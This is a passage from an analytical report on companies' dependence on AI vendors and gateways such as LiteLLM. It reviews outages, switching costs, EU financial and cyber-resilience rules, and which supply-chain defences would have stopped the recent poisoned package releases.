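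One customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it two days later, and LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. LiteLLM had tested the change only with single requests, but the fault appeared only in longer conversations. None of its monitoring measured cache use. LiteLLM says customers use a gateway "precisely so they do not have to track provider quirks", but in this case it failed to handle those quirks for them.

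Another fault did less damage overall but is more worrying for anyone who uses a gateway to keep working when a provider fails, because a provider's failure helped to crash the gateway itself. In September, a LiteLLM customer's model provider kept failing, so the gateway kept retrying. A recent change made the gateway's record of failed attempts roughly double in size with every retry. The gateway also couldn't reach a data store it relied on, which led it to write out the growing record with each request. One process used 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's gateways crashed in two waves.

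In April, LiteLLM gateways at several customers froze for 30 to 120 seconds when their databases briefly stopped responding. The software that supervises the gateways treated them as crashed and shut them down. Gateways other than LiteLLM have such problems too. The hosting company Aptible (2026) had more than an hour of poor performance on 17 July, because requests for a simple list of models were so slow that other requests queued behind them.

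Security worries can also keep a customer on faulty software. At FutureSearch, whose engineer first flagged the malicious LiteLLM release in March, a billing program silently stopped finding cost data after a LiteLLM upgrade. A fix had been available for three weeks, but the company had chosen an older version. It had started staying a release or two behind, partly because of the March attack.

### How hard is it to switch?

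A company can redirect a program's requests to another vendor in minutes, but adjusting the prompts and filters takes longer, and a conversation in progress may not carry over. In February 2026, LiteLLM found that some OpenAI replies contain encrypted items that only the account that created them can use. When the gateway sent a follow-up request through a different account, OpenAI rejected it. Because a conversation can't always move between two accounts at one vendor, a company can't count on moving it smoothly to another vendor.

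The best recent evidence on how hard it is to switch models comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published on 20 November. The committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of the companies, the delivery service DoorDash, had deployed 25 families of these models. According to IANS, DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

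DoorDash's estimate of six months is close to the time the Pentagon took to replace Claude, though both are single cases. The range of switching times within DoorDash is probably more useful to other companies. How long a switch takes seems to depend less on the vendor than on how much the company has built around the model.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees warned removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the foreword to the committees' report says this about earlier Chinese technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. It says replacing AI models "can take months of work". The two Republican chairmen want companies to stop using Chinese models in sensitive work, so they have a reason to make delay sound expensive, but the estimate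 of months is closer to DoorDash's.

The committees argue more convincingly that models are hard to trace. Somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. A company can't plan to replace a model it doesn't know it has. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would also help customers find shared causes of failure.

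### Four ways to depend less on one vendor

| Option | Outage | Withdrawal | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested standby vendor | Helps, except with shared causes | Helps, unless one order covers both vendors | A little worse if the standby receives few requests |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Helps if it runs on separate machines | Helps a great deal for versions already downloaded | No outside model provider, but the company must secure its own server |
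| Contract terms | May bring compensation, but not a working service | May give the company time to move | Can limit what the vendor keeps and speed up warnings |
| Partial separation | Smaller but more frequent outages | The company loses only some tasks | Smaller but more frequent leaks |

A standby vendor is much less useful if nobody has tested the switch. If the switch fails one time in five, again a figure used only for illustration, the nine and a half hours of yearly downtime in the shared-cause example become about 25. A company can test the switch by regularly sending the standby a small share of real requests, which also shows whether prompts written for one model still work on the other. Outside those tests, the standby needs to receive requests only while the main vendor is down. If that is 1% of the time, it receives about 1% of the prompts, so a breach there would probably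 expose far less than a breach of a vendor that gets a copy of every prompt.

An open-weight model is the best protection against withdrawal, because its developer can't switch off a copy a company has already downloaded. Newer versions may come with worse terms, though. The House report mentions licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The American government could also restrict the use of Chinese models. The committees want to keep them out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. According to IANS, the committees also think American developers have yet to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

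Running a model in-house also means paying for chips and for people to look after them. A company that rents the machines still depends on a cloud provider. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A smaller company might keep a modest open model ready for emergencies and accept worse answers for a few hours rather than have none.

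A customer with enough bargaining power can get protective contract terms at little cost. A long notice period would have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut its Claude capacity. It is also useful to require the vendor to report breaches by a deadline and list its own suppliers. A contract can provide compensation for an outage, but a hospital that relies on the model still can't get answers from it while it is down.

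Partial separation means giving different tasks to different vendors. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks a company could plausibly use an open model for one task and Claude for another. If, for example, each of two vendors is down 1% of the time, at least one task will be unavailable nearly 2% of the time, but both will rarely be unavailable at once. The vendors don't back each other up unless each can take over the other's work, and the company then has to maintain that backup as well.

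For most companies, it seems sensible to prepare a standby vendor only for work that can't wait, and to give that vendor as little data as possible. Copying everything to a second vendor raises the risk of a leak for all of the company's data, partly to protect work that could have waited.

### What financial regulators require

Banks have faced this problem for longer than AI companies, mainly with cloud services. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It doesn't require them to have two vendors for everything.

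DORA requires firms to examine concentration before they sign a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function. Naskar's *Article 29, Preliminary Assessment Of ICT Concentration Risk At Entity Level* reproduces the test. A firm must consider whether the contract would leave it with a provider that is "not easily substitutable", or with several contracts for such functions with the same provider or closely connected ones. It must then weigh the benefits and costs of alternatives, such as using different providers. This seems better than requiring a minimum number of vendors, since a second contract adds little protection if both providers rely on the same company.

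The same article, as quoted in Cyberday's *Article 29*, requires firms to assess whether "long or complex chains of subcontracting" could prevent them from fully monitoring the work. A bank that buys a chatbot from a software company would therefore have reason to ask whose model the chatbot uses and where that model runs.

Some evidence suggests that outside suppliers deserve this attention. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the law. If suppliers cause a third of technology failures, a second vendor would do little about the other two-thirds. Some firms are also under pressure to go beyond an assessment. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) covers clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and whose failure could affect a whole market.

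DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important technology providers directly. The authorities can request information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that on 2 December officials said specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future, without giving a timetable. Even if the authorities designate a developer, each bank will remain responsible for its own contracts and for continuing to operate when the developer's model is unavailable.

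## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

Pinning dependencies or waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected most users from the poisoned LiteLLM and TanStack releases. Trusted publishing and attestations would have helped much less, because in two of the three attacks the malware came from the project's real release pipeline. At Fireworks AI, limiting what the company could store and access would have helped more than any package setting.

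The table assumes that whoever was best placed to use a defence had used it properly, and that the attackers would not have tried another route. For Mercor and Fireworks, it covers only what those companies and their customers could have done. In the first two rows, "stopped" means the malware would not have reached users who had the defence, although the bad release would still have existed.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October | Mercor | Fireworks AI |
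|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to an exact fingerprint | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Unknown |
| One-day minimum release age | Stopped | Stopped | Reduced | Stopped | Unknown |
| Trusted publishing | Reduced | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Provenance attestations | Reduced | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unknown |
| Two-person approval | No effect | Unknown | No effect | No effect | No effect |
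| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Stopped | Stopped | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Complete revocation after a leak | Stopped | No effect | Stopped | Unknown | Reduced |
| Blocking unexpected outgoing traffic | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unknown | Unknown |
| Component inventories | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unknown | No effect |
| Limits on vendors' keys and data | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduced | Reduced |

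These judgements are based on the public post-mortems, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them. Several of the Fireworks entries are unknown because the company hasn't said how the attackers first got its credentials. The Mercor entries rely on the company's statement that the intruder got in through malware in LiteLLM.

### Pinning

Pinning works because a poisoned release is usually a new version, and a program with pinned dependencies keeps using the versions its developers last chose. In March, pinning protected everyone who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image.

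The pin has to be an exact fingerprint, because a label can later point to malicious code, as Trivy's version tags and LiteLLM's `main-stable` image tag did.

Pinning can also fail if the installer gets its files from somewhere an attacker can write to. *TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) shows that TanStack's release job used a frozen lockfile, a list of exact versions that the installer may not change. But the job took its files from a shared cache that the attackers had altered, so the pins didn't protect the release. TanStack's users could still have protected themselves by pinning its packages.

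The main weakness of pinning is that somebody eventually has to update the pin. Many teams use a program that automatically proposes each new version, sometimes within an hour of its release. Pinning gives these teams little protection from a poisoned release if they accept the updates without a delay, but if they never accept them, they keep every known flaw in the version they pinned.

### Waiting a day

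A minimum release age makes updates less risky. The installer checks when the registry received each version, ignores any that are too new, and chooses the newest of the rest. It does the same for transitive dependencies. The registry records the upload time itself, so an attacker can't make a new release look old.

Waiting one day before installing new package versions would have avoided all three poisoned releases. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's March releases after two hours and 32 minutes and its October release after an hour and 44 minutes. The TanStack packages were also gone within hours.

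The wait would have prevented only some of the harm in October, because that attack also poisoned Docker images. A setting in pip or npm doesn't affect those images, which a different program downloads. A company would need a separate rule for images and another for the steps in its release pipelines.

Waiting a day before installing a new release is not always enough. The longest exposure window in the Ultralytics attack was about twelve hours, but the impostor torchtriton package was available for about five days. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the engineer William Woodruff reviewed ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of less than a week. A week's wait would therefore stop more attacks than a day's, though each extra day would add less benefit.

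Some attacks go undetected for longer than anyone could practically wait before installing a new release. In 2024 somebody put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool, after spending years earning its maintainer's trust. The backdoor was discovered about five weeks after the first bad release. An attacker can also write malware that does nothing for its first two weeks, although this wouldn't hide it from people who read the code.

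### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

The usual objection to waiting before installing a new release is that it only works because other people don't wait. If everyone waits a day, nobody will notice that a release is malicious before they all install it.

The March attack supports this objection. An engineer at FutureSearch found the malware because it froze his computer, which could not have happened if he had waited to install it. Ordinary users also found the Ultralytics malware, when they saw a cryptocurrency miner running in their applications. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor when he looked into why his logins had become slightly slower.

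Security companies found the other two attacks. LiteLLM credits Aikido Security with discovering the May campaign that hit TanStack. In October a researcher at Upwind reported the malicious LiteLLM release less than half an hour after it appeared on PyPI, and almost an hour before LiteLLM knew about it. These companies examine new packages as part of their business and get publicity when they find malware, so they have no reason to delay reporting it.

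If everyone waited to install new releases, defenders would lose the discoveries that early users make by accident. These discoveries matter most when malware gets past automatic scanners but causes noticeable problems on a real machine. However, some people will probably always install a release on its first day, including developers who need a new feature.

Waiting before installing new releases also protects people who don't wait. If most publishers wait a day, a worm such as Mini Shai-Hulud spreads to few new victims before the registry removes the packages it has already infected, so it is a little unfair to call people who wait free riders.

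Registries could hold every release for some hours while scanners examine it, so that nobody would have to install it before it had been checked. This would also delay urgent fixes for everyone. Registries could let some releases through early, but attackers would then try to get theirs treated as urgent.

Defenders can also find the weakness before there is any malware. Carta's company sells a tool called Depi, which he says mapped the whole route into TanStack's pipeline on 16 April, 25 days before the attack. The tool detected that a job that ran outsiders' code shared a cache with a job that could publish. Carta says the company warned its customers who used TanStack's packages, but he doesn't mention warning TanStack, which could have fixed the problem for everyone.

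Carta made this claim after the attack, and he has a product to sell. But it is plausible, because the mistake was visible in TanStack's public configuration files. Free tools also look for this kind of mistake. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM added one of them, zizmor, to its pipeline after March.

### Waiting and urgent fixes

The harder objection to answer is that a new version may fix a flaw attackers are already using, and a company that waits to install it remains exposed.

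LiteLLM now assumes that attacks begin as soon as it releases a fix. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, say attack traffic used to follow security advisories but now follows releases, because AI models can find a flaw by comparing the old and new code. Each day of waiting to install a fix is therefore more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

Teams that watched LiteLLM's own page had just over five days to update before the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw in its login check. A company that waited a day before installing the update would have been in time, but one that waited a week would not. One case can't establish the right waiting period, but this one suggests that a day is a better default than a week for software that strangers can reach over the internet.

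Most tools allow exceptions to their waiting periods. Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates, skips the wait for security fixes. pnpm, an installer for npm packages, lets a company exempt a whole package or a single version.

Exempting a single version from the delay on new releases is safer than exempting the whole package. LiteLLM was releasing many fixes in October, and a customer might reasonably have exempted the whole package to get them quickly. The customer's systems could then have installed the malicious version 1.107.0 within minutes. Before exempting a version, somebody should check that a published advisory names it as the fix, because attackers can also write "urgent security update" in a release's description.

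LiteLLM has tried giving some customers a security fix before attackers can see it. On 6 October it finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only companies with an enterprise licence. The flaw let an outsider who could reach the gateway become its administrator and, in some setups, run any code on the machine. Until 27 October, LiteLLM gave the fix only to those customers, through a temporary private registry.

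This required LiteLLM to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of three weeks on fixes for older versions. Jensen and colleagues say the registry was easier than making sure that every customer knew about the fix and had installed it, which delayed disclosure of the flaw by a week.

Private fixes also leave out companies without a licence. They were not affected this time, but the next critical flaw may be in the free version. When LiteLLM announced the plan, it was still considering how to include these users. If it lets anyone join, attackers can join too and compare the versions.

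### Controls on publishing

With trusted publishing, LiteLLM would not have had the stored PyPI token that attackers took in March. But all the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, so the malicious scanner might have requested a short-lived token and published with it. Trusted publishing would have stopped this attack only if LiteLLM had also run the scanner separately. TanStack and, by October, LiteLLM were already using trusted publishing, but attackers still published through their pipelines.

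Attestations have a similar limit. They can expose an upload from outside the usual pipeline, as in March, if the project normally provides them and users refuse releases without one. Carta fairly calls them a "trust amplifier" when the pipeline itself is compromised, because a valid attestation may persuade a cautious user to accept malware. Attestations also take effort to check. OpenAI was installing extra software to check them when the TanStack attack reached the company.

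Two-person approval prevents one person, or a thief with one person's account, from publishing alone. It would not have stopped the March attack, because the thief uploaded straight to PyPI. In October the attacker had tokens belonging to two engineers and so satisfied the rule without either engineer approving anything.

TanStack's release job started whenever someone added code to the main branch. If the job had needed approval to start, the approver would probably have seen a normal change and agreed. Requiring approval between upload and public release would have been more useful, because the approver would have seen 84 versions that nobody had planned. GitHub, which owns npm, announced plans for a step like this in December 2025.

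LiteLLM's usual rule, which required a device in its office, was a better design than approval from any two accounts, because an attacker with a stolen token doesn't have the device. However, an owner could turn the rule off alone. A reliable approval rule should also require two people to change it.

### Narrow credentials and complete revocation

Credentials that grant only the access a job needs and expire quickly limit what a thief can do with them. In March, running the scanner in a separate environment would have prevented it from accessing LiteLLM's publishing tokens.

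TanStack's publishing credential was already narrow and short-lived, but its test job had too much access. The job used `pull_request_target`, the same risky trigger as Trivy's workflow. According to Carta, this trigger let the altered files into the cache that later release jobs used. The ordinary trigger for pull requests would have kept them in a separate cache.

In the October attack on LiteLLM, a narrower token on the company's agent platform could not have overridden the protection on the release repository. But a token that can add code to a branch may be enough to run a workflow, and the attacker used a workflow to steal the two engineers' tokens. The attacker might then have found another way to publish, so the table lists the effect as "reduced".

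Revoking the exposed credentials would have been a more certain defence. If LiteLLM had revoked the leaked master key in May, the attacker could not have used it in October. If Aqua had replaced all its credentials at once after the first theft from Trivy, the March attackers would have lost the access they relied on. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that its credentials were being misused, and attackers used valid credentials to read Uber's data the next day.

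Companies get this wrong partly because they need a list of every system that accepts a credential and every program that will break without it, and that list is usually out of date. Copies of credentials also turn up in unexpected places. In March, LiteLLM fixed a fault that could write customers' keys in plain text to logs and monitoring tools.

The best way to check that a key has been revoked is to try using it. If LiteLLM had tried the old master key, it would have found within seconds that the key still worked. This test should be part of the procedure for every leak, because a record marked "revoked" is only evidence that somebody meant to revoke the key.

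### Why LiteLLM's reforms after March didn't prevent October

After the March attack, LiteLLM quickly paused releases, replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches, and brought in the security firms Veria Labs and Google's Mandiant. Six days after the attack it published a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline. It also planned to wait before upgrading its own dependencies.

Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes to the pipeline. Each had a sensible purpose, but the October attacker got around all of them:

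| Reform after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Tests and scans run separately, and releases have their own repository | The owner's token opened every repository |
| Trusted publishing to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline did the publishing |
| Nobody can change a Docker version tag after release | The attacker published a new version, and general tags such as `latest` can still move |
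| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images |

The reforms made it harder to steal a publishing credential from the pipeline, as attackers had done in March, but did much less to stop someone who could control the pipeline.

One of the March weaknesses also remained in October. LiteLLM had promised to reduce the number of secrets its pipeline could read, but according to Jensen and Wang, the pipeline still exposed tokens for several internal systems and the two engineers' GitHub tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) adds that the attacker's workflows sent the GitHub tokens to a public web service for receiving data.

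Security audits did not reveal the leaked master key either. LiteLLM (2026) announced on 30 March, the same day as the new pipeline, that it would redo its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. It announced an updated SOC 2 report on 8 September, when the key had been public for 104 days.

LiteLLM's work on the private registry may have made things worse. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to release more fixes for older versions, while its release engineers were already publishing everything twice. Overworked teams often drop slow safety steps first, but LiteLLM doesn't link the rule change to the extra work, and the attacker could have changed the rule anyway.

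After the October attack, LiteLLM removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It treated every credential as stolen and began revoking the tokens for all its internal systems and vendors. This was drastic, but it meant LiteLLM didn't have to decide which leaked keys mattered, a decision that had gone wrong in May.

It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November, starting with a development version, it has used keyless signing for releases, which relies on a short-lived certificate, as attestations do, instead of a stored key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and users don't have to decide whether to trust a replacement after a breach, as they did in October. GitHub did not show that key change as verified until a week later.

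Keyless signing would not have prevented the October attack, since the real pipeline would have signed the malware too. On 2 November, LiteLLM announced changes to how often it releases software, which could help more. It is also testing a long-term support version, which normally gets fixes but few new features. Customers who use one have fewer updates to check and less reason to install each new release immediately.

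LiteLLM opened its permanent private registry on 12 November. It also had its code reviewed through Patch the Planet, a programme that the security company Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. According to LiteLLM (2026), fixes from that review would take three to four weeks to release, starting in late November. The fixes should make the gateway harder to break into, but a review of the product's code is unlikely to find an old key that somebody forgot to revoke.

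### Outgoing traffic, inventories and vendors

A company can also stop stolen data from leaving. A release pipeline usually needs to contact only a few addresses, such as a package registry and GitHub, so the company can block all others. This could have blocked the web service that received LiteLLM's stolen GitHub tokens in October and the lookalike addresses that the LiteLLM malware used.

Restricting outbound connections would not have blocked everything. Some of the March malware could upload stolen data to GitHub, which most pipelines have to reach. torchtriton sent data inside DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up web addresses, and many companies forget to restrict these. An attacker with an owner's access may also be able to remove the restrictions. They are least practical on developers' laptops, because developers need access to most of the web.

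A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a product. A company that has one can quickly check whether it uses a bad version and replace the affected credentials sooner, though the inventory doesn't prevent an attack. It has to include transitive dependencies, since many companies got LiteLLM through another package. It should also cover tools that run only in the pipeline. Trivy was not part of LiteLLM's product, so an ordinary inventory would not have listed it.

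Inventories of models are less developed. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list them as a defence against tampered models, along with signed files and running a model's loading code in isolation. Cesarano and Monperrus say a complete record is difficult because one model may combine several parent models and datasets from different organisations, which current attestation formats can't describe. Even a basic list of the models a company uses and where each came from would make it easier to act on a warning from a site such as Hugging Face.

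A company's best defence against attacks on vendors that hold its data is to give them less of it. Mercor says many of its clients did this by keeping the work on their own platforms. Cursor's key for Fireworks was read-only, which is good practice, but it gave access to a folder containing old records with other credentials in them.

A vendor needs some of the customer's data to do its work. But customers can usually decide, without the vendor's cooperation, how long an access key lasts, which folder it opens and whether old records stay in that folder.

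### What do these defences cost, and how many companies use them?

The software is mostly free. pnpm introduced a minimum release age in September 2025, and npm and pip have since added similar settings. The expense is the staff time needed to apply them everywhere and handle exceptions.

OpenAI's rollout of defences still hadn't reached every device almost six weeks after the Axios attack led the company to speed it up. Smaller companies with less funding may need even longer, although they have fewer devices to change. They may also have to pay for new staff. LiteLLM was advertising for a security engineer and a pipeline engineer three days after the March attack.

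Adoption is growing but far from complete. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. Over 20% of that year's uploads came through it, and 17% had an attestation. These figures don't measure how many users check attestations. The best figure for pinning is PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs in March took the latest version.

Defaults probably matter more than advice. pnpm 11, released in 2026, waits one day before installing a newly published package version unless the user changes the setting, so it also protects people who have never heard of a minimum release age. A company that wants quick results could start with this delay, then revoke old credentials and separate its publishing jobs from everything else, all without a new product.

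### Who pays for volunteers' security?

Many packages that AI companies rely on are not maintained by a company. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. A volunteer may not have the time to rebuild a release pipeline or the money to hire somebody who can.

Most of the money for open-source security comes from large technology companies, foundations and a few governments. In January 2026 Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. In March a group of companies including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation's open-source security projects. GitHub has a fund that pays and trains maintainers, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on widely used software. The companies' contributions are small compared with the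 billions of dollars they spend on data centres.

Funding a registry can protect more people than funding one project, because an improvement at PyPI, such as a faster quarantine, protects all its users. But a registry can't fix mistakes in a project's pipeline. Paid reviews can add to a maintainer's work, since somebody has to check and release each fix.

Lack of money doesn't explain the LiteLLM attacks very well. Aqua and LiteLLM both have paying customers, yet both left credentials working after a leak. Lack of money is a better explanation for projects like TanStack, where a small group maintains software that much larger companies use.

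### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, places most of the responsibility on manufacturers, its term for companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union. The law applies in stages, and the duty to report came first.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller report within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users. The duty covers products that were already on sale when it took effect.

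Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. They must also choose components carefully, including free ones, and tell a component's maintainers if they find a flaw in it. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

They will also have to keep a component inventory, but the law requires it to cover only top-level dependencies. A product that got LiteLLM through another package could meet that requirement without listing LiteLLM.

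Volunteers who publish software without selling it have no duties under the Act. Foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined under the Act. A registry such as PyPI isn't responsible for packages just because it hosts them.

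The Act covers an AI company's desktop app and the online services the app needs to work. It usually does not cover a model that customers reach only through a website or an API, though other EU rules, such as the NIS2 directive on network security, may apply. A breach like the one at Fireworks would therefore probably not come under the Act.

LiteLLM sells an enterprise licence for its gateway, so it probably counts as a manufacturer under the Act if it has customers in the EU. The October attack came 40 days after the reporting duty began. Version 1.107.0 closely fits the Act's definition of a severe incident, which includes one that puts malicious code into a product or its users' systems. LiteLLM published its first notice the same day and its full account two days later, so meeting a 24-hour deadline would not have been hard. The Act may make more difference at companies that would otherwise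 not disclose an attack.
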